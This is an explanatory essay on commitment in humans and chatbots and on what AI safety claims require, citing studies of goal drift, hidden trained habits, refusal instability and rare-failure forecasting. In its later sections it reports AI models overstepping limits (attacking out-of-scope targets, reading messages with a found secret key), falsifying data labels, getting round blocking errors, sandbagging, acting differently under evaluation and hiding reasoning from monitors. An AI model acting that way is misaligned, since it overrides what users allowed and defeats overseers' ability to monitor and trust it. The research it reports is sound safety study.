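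Brain scans support the behavioural evidence. Researchers have been able to tell from activity in the visual cortex which of two striped patterns a person was remembering after both had disappeared from the screen.

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain keeps an item in mind. On the traditional account, some of the neurons that represent the item keep firing until the person needs it. Recordings of neurons that fire throughout a delay support this account. Its critics reply that averaging over many trials can make short, scattered bursts look like continuous firing. On their "activity-silent" account, temporary changes in the connections between neurons can preserve the item while the neurons fire little or not at all, and later activity brings it back.

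Either mechanism would be enough for a commitment, because both leave the brain in a state that depends on what the player chose. An activity-silent memory would be hard to detect with a scanner, so a scan that found no trace of the otter between questions wouldn't prove that the player had forgotten it. A chatbot has no close equivalent of such storage, because its weights normally don't change during a conversation and the text determines its activations.

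A player also needn't keep the object in working memory for the whole game. In *Reconstructing faces from fMRI patterns using deep generative neural networks*, each person chose one of 20 faces before the scan, then imagined it whenever a grey square appeared, about 52 times on average, with other pictures in between. The researchers then compared the average brain activity with all 20 faces. The design depends on people recalling the same choice repeatedly, as a player must after each question.

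*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, concludes that the brain's representations of imagined things are less precise than those of things people see, but last longer. Programs trained on brain activity from seeing transfer best to imagining for high-level features. This fits the idea that a player can reliably recall "a dog" without recalling every detail of one.

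### Signals that come before a choice

If a scanner could predict a person's choice before they knew it, their answer might seem to be fixed before they had chosen. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, looked for signals that would allow this. They scanned 14 people who repeatedly chose which of two patterns to imagine, for example green horizontal stripes or red vertical ones. Participants pressed a button as soon as they had decided, imagined the pattern for ten seconds, and then reported which it was and how vivid it had been.

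While people were imagining a pattern, a program could identify it from activity in four visual areas with 64% to 69% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%. The program also did better than chance up to 11 seconds before the button press. Another program used activity from before the decision to predict whether the image would be vivid, with 62.2% accuracy.

The signal's early timing makes it hard to interpret as a hidden decision. People took about 5.5 seconds on average to decide, so a signal 11 seconds before the button press usually came before the instruction to choose. Koenig-Robert and Pearson suggest that weak images of both patterns come and go on their own, and that a person deciding what to imagine may pick whichever is stronger at the time. On this account, the early signal is a leaning that influences the choice. They also cite evidence that people can cancel a movement after the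 brain activity that predicts it has begun, so a predictive signal doesn't necessarily settle what a person will do.

The evidence for the signal itself has weaknesses. People switched patterns from one trial to the next 58.59% of the time, so a program could reach that accuracy by predicting a switch every time. Koenig-Robert and Pearson replied with a program trained only on patterns that people had seen, which couldn't have learned their habits of choosing. It still found a modest signal in the primary visual cortex before the decision. People might also have started imagining a pattern before they pressed the button. A separate experiment with eight of the participants suggested otherwise, but the researchers admit that this doesn't rule out early imagining during the scans.

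Similar studies of other choices also report small effects. According to a review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, programs have predicted simple movements with 55% to 60% accuracy up to seven seconds before people reported deciding. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) defends such results against the criticism that the signals are left over from the previous choice.

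Low accuracy doesn't show that nothing was settled, since these programs often fail even when the person is already imagining the pattern. But 60% accuracy isn't enough to conclude that a choice was already fixed. In the language models that Zhang and colleagues studied, preferences also appeared early and often reversed. And, as with a probe, the fact that a program can read a signal doesn't show that the brain uses it to answer questions.

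### An earlier choice that guides the answers

We can now say what an honest player seems to have that neither determinism nor a dispositional commitment guarantees. It has four parts:

1. **A choice.** Before the first question, something happens that settles the object.
2. **An alternative.** After exactly the same words, the player could have settled on a different object.
3. **A lasting state.** The choice leaves the player in a state that it can still use when the questions arrive.
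4. **Guidance.** That state guides all the later answers, so a different choice would have led to different answers.

Let h be the words up to "Ready", S the state that the choice leaves behind, qᵢ a question and aᵢ the answer to it. An ideal player of this kind has more than one possible S after the same h, and answers by a rule of the form

aᵢ = g(S, qᵢ)

The late player has no such S.

The second part requires only that something other than the words of the prompt made the difference, which can be true even if the brain is deterministic. Koenig-Robert and Pearson's participants saw the same prompt on every trial, and chose one pattern 50.44% of the time and the other 49.56%. Their brains may have been in different states each time, and those states may have determined every choice.

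| | Person who silently says "otter" | Chatbot with no private memory | Chatbot that samples a word and writes it in a private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice before the first question | Yes | Only if the opening already settles the object | Yes |
| A possible alternative after the same words | Yes | No, if those words settle the object | Yes |
| A lasting state | Yes, unless the player forgets | Only what it can work out again from the text | Yes, while the software keeps supplying the note |
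| Guidance of all later answers | For the animal and what follows from it, apart from mistakes | Only if its answer policy fits one object | For the word and what follows from it, apart from mistakes |

If a chatbot has no private memory, the same visible words can't leave it in a different state that lasts into later turns, because a random draw can affect those turns only by changing the words. A private note, like those used in the hangman games run by Baldelli and colleagues, makes this possible because it can differ while the visible words stay the same.

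With greedy decoding, a chatbot would write the same word in its note after every identical opening, so it would have no alternative. Its answer would still be just as fixed, and the note would guide its replies in the same way. Having an alternative matters only if we want to say that the chatbot chose the word, and even then a person who picks 7 every time is an awkward case. It seems reasonable to treat the second part as a condition for choosing, and the other three as conditions for an earlier event to have fixed the answer.

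This sense of commitment is stronger than a dispositional one because it requires a particular history, and the chatbot that always answers as if its number were 7 doesn't have that history. It also leaves more room for mistakes, because one wrong answer about otters doesn't undo the earlier choice.

The note also leaves as much undecided as a person's silently chosen word does. If the questioner asks whether the otter is asleep, a person who silently chose "otter" and a chatbot that wrote it in its note would both have to make something up or say that they hadn't decided. A fair comparison would therefore use only questions that the word "otter" already answers.

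## Which kind of commitment a safety claim needs

A player who silently picks an otter could have picked a duck, and the game depends on that freedom. Safety claims are about conduct, where such freedom is usually unwelcome. A company that says its assistant never spends a customer's money without asking means that the assistant will ask first in every conversation. The claim doesn't depend on whether the assistant chose this policy or whether anyone can find out about it in advance. Always choosing "elephant" made the hangman player bad at keeping secrets, but customers want an assistant to be that predictable about purchases.

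Engineers often put safety claims into a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument has to cover conversations that haven't happened yet, so something about those conversations must already be settled. There are four candidates for what that is.

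| Candidate | What it guarantees | How to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeatable reply | The same words after exactly the same conversation | Send the same conversation many times | The user changes the wording, or the reply is bad every time |
| A stored statement of intent | Later steps can use the statement | Read it, then change it and see whether the conduct changes | The chatbot doesn't follow it, or something unwritten guides the conduct |
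| A disposition that is stable across situations | Good conduct over a stated range of situations, up to a stated failure rate | Sample many replies in many different situations | Real use falls outside the range, or the chatbot behaves differently in tests |
| A public undertaking | Someone has to answer for bad conduct | Compare what happened with what was promised | The promise is vague, easy to change or impossible to enforce |

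Safety claims also differ in what has to be settled. A refusal can be the same in every conversation, so training alone could produce it. Instructions differ between customers, so a chatbot can follow them only if they are in its context. Testing honesty means comparing what the chatbot says with what is true, including what it has done, so the tester needs a separate record of its actions.

### A repeatable reply covers one wording

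Suppose the shopping assistant uses greedy decoding on a machine where the same input always gets the same reply, which ordinary services don't guarantee. A tester writes "Please get me a new printer" a thousand times, and each time the assistant asks for approval before buying one. But if a customer writes "My printer died and I have a deadline, sort it out", the assistant may order a printer without asking, and do so every time it gets that message.

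Greedy replies can also hide a failure on the wording that the tester used. Suppose that after the tester's message the network gives asking a probability of 0.9999 and buying a probability of 0.0001. Greedy decoding always asks. If the public service samples at a temperature of 1, the assistant will buy without asking in about one conversation in 10,000. Over a million such conversations,

expected failures = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

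A test that samples its replies could easily miss this too. With 1,000 conversations, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 30,000.

The company could also use greedy decoding for its customers, which would make this message safe and remove rare failures on most others. But customers write many different messages, and if a few of them make buying even slightly more likely than asking, the model will buy every time it receives one of those.

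Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small models with public weights, using each combination of four temperatures and five seeds, and collected 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across the 20 combinations, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The table gives the share that received more than one label when only the seed changed.

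| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of this variation came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5's five greedy replies were identical to the last character, but in nine of those cases the judge did not give all five the same label. Many of the other changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests whose labels changed, averaged over all 20 settings, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. All four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those.

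Larsen also found that one greedy reply from Llama matched the majority label of its five greedy replies 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for replies sampled at a temperature of 1. He concludes that a single test is reliable with greedy decoding. That is true if users also get greedy replies, but if they get sampled ones, the 98.7% shows only that greedy tests agree with each other.

Repeatability is still useful after something has gone wrong. If the assistant bought a printer without asking the customer, and that failure has a probability of one in 10,000, an engineer who resends the conversation will need about 10,000 attempts on average to see it again. With the saved seed and a deterministic server, the failure recurs on the first attempt. The engineer can then check how removing a sentence from the conversation changes the probabilities just before the purchase. Looking only at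 the new reply would be misleading, because almost any edit could make such a rare failure disappear, even with the same random draw.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Nobody can run a million conversations for every claim. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the risk of large-scale use from much smaller tests. Instead of recording only whether a message led to bad conduct, they measure how likely it is to do so. If pᵢ is this probability for message i, and the chatbot gives one sampled reply to each of n messages, the chance of at least one failure is

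1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 10,000 messages and a probability of 0.0001 for each, the chance is about 63%.

The same average can describe very different chatbots. If one message in 1,000 has a failure probability of 0.1 and the others have none, a million messages will again lead to about 100 failures. But a customer who often writes that kind of message will see a failure about one in every ten times they send one. Jones and colleagues focus on these worst messages because most of the risk often comes from them.

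Their method takes the ten highest probabilities in a test and extends the pattern to larger numbers of messages. Let p(n) be the probability that only one message in n exceeds. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(n)), and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

In practice this means that −log p(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is two-thirds:

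| Number of messages, n | −log p(n) | p(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 26% | Forecast |

If no message in a developer's test of 1,000 carried a risk much above 1%, this forecast implies that about one message in a million would carry a risk above 26%.

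Jones and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of bad conduct. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions with two possible actions. The bad option would increase the model's power, keep it from being taken offline, or move its weights or important information elsewhere. They tested 100 to 1,000 system prompts and used the results to forecast the highest probability of the bad option among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

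On average, the forecasts were off by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the small test had made the bad option likelier than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers also forecast how many system prompts would make the bad option likelier. Those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

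So a developer can learn something about failures that never occurred in a test. But the method assumes the test messages and the real ones are of the same kind. If the assistant's tests were all about office supplies, extrapolating from them won't show what it does when a customer asks it to book a hospital appointment.

### A written goal may not guide conduct

An agent that works for hours on one customer's task needs that customer's goal in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether this is enough to prevent goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. They had language models manage the investments of an imaginary firm. The system prompt gave a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news articles and emails containing pressure to raise profits,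 but no instruction to change its goal.

The researchers compared the share of each model's budget that went into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. When the prompt just stated the goal, the four models, all from 2024, scored 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift in every case.

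The models had more trouble when the prompt told them to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal even after 64 rounds (more than 90,000 tokens). Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones, so a tester who looked only at purchases would have missed much of the drift.

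Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. Filling the context with an equally long stretch of one repeated token caused little drift, so distance from the prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. They treat this as suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

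Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 rounds in models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before replying usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out.

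In another experiment, the researchers tested whether changing the stored goal would change the models' conduct. After the models had sought profits for 15 rounds, the researchers replaced that goal in the system prompt with cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on seeking profits. The new goal was in those two models' context but didn't guide what they did, so it was not a stored commitment in the sense used for the secret object.

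These results depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in order, most of the same models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Unclear instructions accounted for part of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini drifted when it took over under a vaguer prompt, but kept to the goal under a prompt specifying that its budget included the stocks it already held.

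A statement in the model's own words can fail in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. In a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning every time, but still often attacked targets outside them.

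### Conduct can be settled without a written goal

A trained habit can guide a model even if nothing in the conversation describes it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned from example conversations, and others from documents that described the habit and were inspired by *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). All were also trained not to admit to the habit. In the tests, the system prompt gave each model only a fictional name and maker, yet every one showed its habit more strongly than the original model did.

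An investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned the models and made ten guesses about each one's habit. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the agent used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it had the best additional tool, which produced many varied pieces of text for the model to continue. Tools for examining the network's activations helped less. The agent had a generous ten guesses and knew that there was a habit to find, so an auditor of an ordinary chatbot would have a harder job.

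The habit is arguably stored in the weights, but not as a sentence that an auditor could read or that the model uses when it replies. In practice, the auditor has to work out the habit from what the model does. If training can produce unwanted conduct without a written goal, it can produce a reliable refusal in the same way.

OpenAI's tests of office assistants show the effects of both training and written instructions. The tasks were deliberately confusing, and some could lead the model to make a purchase or payment without permission. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

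| Model | Unauthorised transactions, no written policy | Unauthorised transactions, with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Most of the improvement in Sol, the older model, came from the written policy. Astra did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it, probably because OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with actions of this kind. Neither model reached zero, even with the policy.

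### Why it still matters that people can read a plan

Written plans still matter in practice despite these results. On a long task, an agent must track what it has done and what remains, and it can't recover all of this from its weights. The private notes in the hangman games showed how much a record can help. Arike and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued transcripts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although most such differences were not statistically significant.

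If complicated misconduct requires written steps, someone may be able to read them and intervene. Written reasoning can also reveal intentions that actions leave unclear. For example, a model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be holding back on purpose, and its answers could be the same either way.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contains. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

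OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more without writing out any reasoning. In one test, just telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test without being caught, it could.

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it could conceal only misconduct simple enough to do without written reasoning. But the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning has grown, and OpenAI says that if later models continue the trend, it would soon have much less confidence in its present monitoring. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within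 a year written reasoning will very probably no longer serve its current purpose.

Reading a model's plans is therefore most useful when the model has written one down. If it writes that it will ignore a restriction and then does so, the plan is good evidence of what happened. Finding no such plan in its reasoning used to be fairly reassuring, but is becoming less so.

### What a stable disposition requires

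The claim that an assistant asks before buying is a claim about its disposition. The disposition has to be as broad as a commitment to a secret object, but a safety claim can allow for a small rate of failure. Let C be the situations that the claim covers, p(x) the probability that the chatbot breaks the rule in situation x, and ε the highest acceptable probability. The claim is then

p(x) ≤ ε for every x in C

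This is stricter than saying that the average of p(x) is below ε. A chatbot that fails one time in ten on one message in 1,000, and never on the rest, has an average failure rate of 0.01%, but it violates the stricter claim for any ε below 10%. Testing a random sample of situations gives direct evidence only about the average. To learn about the worst cases, a tester has to search for them or rely on a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues.

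Whether a safety claim holds depends heavily on how widely C is drawn. After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI built two tests of how a model reacts when something blocks its work. In one, a second model had refused permission for an action. Astra never tried to get round the refusal, while Sol did in 5% of runs. In the other, the obstacle was a warning or an error message in the work environment, and Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. If OpenAI had run only the first test, it might have concluded that Astra respects restrictions in general.

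A few words in the instructions can make as much difference as the kind of obstacle. In AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. A safety claim based only on the clearer instructions would underestimate the failure rate with the vaguer ones by a factor of 30.

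Audit results depend just as much on which situations the audit includes. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts through ordinary conversation, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also consult a set of longer test conversations, it identified the habit of deferring in 41 attempts and the concern for animals in only 37.

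Evaluators can take realistic situations from past use. OpenAI collected 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol redo that turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret key it found to read messages without asking. At Astra's rate of about 0.06%, a million similar tasks would produce roughly 630 flags. OpenAI cautions that outside customers use the model differently from its staff.

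Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra on a simulated research task before its release. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, so a short test would probably have missed the behaviour. Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

A chatbot might also behave well only when it suspects a test. Its disposition would then resemble the finkish wire, because the test conditions would help produce the good result. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. For this reason, and because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

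The evidence from past coding tasks is somewhat better on this point. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This doesn't rule out suspicions that a model never wrote down, which matters more as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

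On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will be reliable in other settings. That seems right, but the tests still support a claim about a disposition with stated limits, such as "in coding tasks like these, a monitor flags serious misconduct less than once in 1,000 turns", rather than the unqualified claim that Astra stays within its instructions.

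### Undertakings to which someone can be held

Kripke's objection applies to conduct too, since even a stable disposition doesn't determine what a chatbot ought to do. It also doesn't determine who is responsible for a failure. A public promise can establish both. If a shop promises that its assistant will always ask before buying, the assistant breaks that promise when it buys a printer without approval, even if it has always bought things without asking, and the customer knows to ask the shop for a refund.

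The assistant's own promise wouldn't achieve this. The assistant can write "I will always ask first" just as chatbots have claimed to be thinking of a word when they hadn't chosen one. The next customer's conversation won't normally contain that sentence, and the assistant has no money to pay for a mistake. The company has to take responsibility for the promise for it to bind anyone.

AI companies publish commitments about their most capable models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the Critical level of cybersecurity capability needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Because OpenAI had published the threshold beforehand, outsiders could ask whether the company had done what the framework required.

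In May, OpenAI (2026) also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices fit legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. OpenAI says it will update the framework as its processes and the law change.

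Such flexibility is reasonable when the technology changes quickly, but it weakens the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three policies in which companies say they may revise the policy over time and intend to explore oversight by boards or third parties. A company can hardly break a commitment that only states an intention to explore oversight. If it can also relax a threshold just before its model reaches it, publishing the threshold does little to constrain the company. Legal requirements are harder for one company to change. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States.

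A company is also limited in what it can honestly promise. It controls whether it runs a test, publishes the failures or withdraws a model, so it can promise to do those things. It has less control over each reply. A promise that an assistant will never buy anything without permission is credible only if the company has good evidence about the assistant's disposition, or has built the shop's payment system to reject any order the customer hasn't approved.
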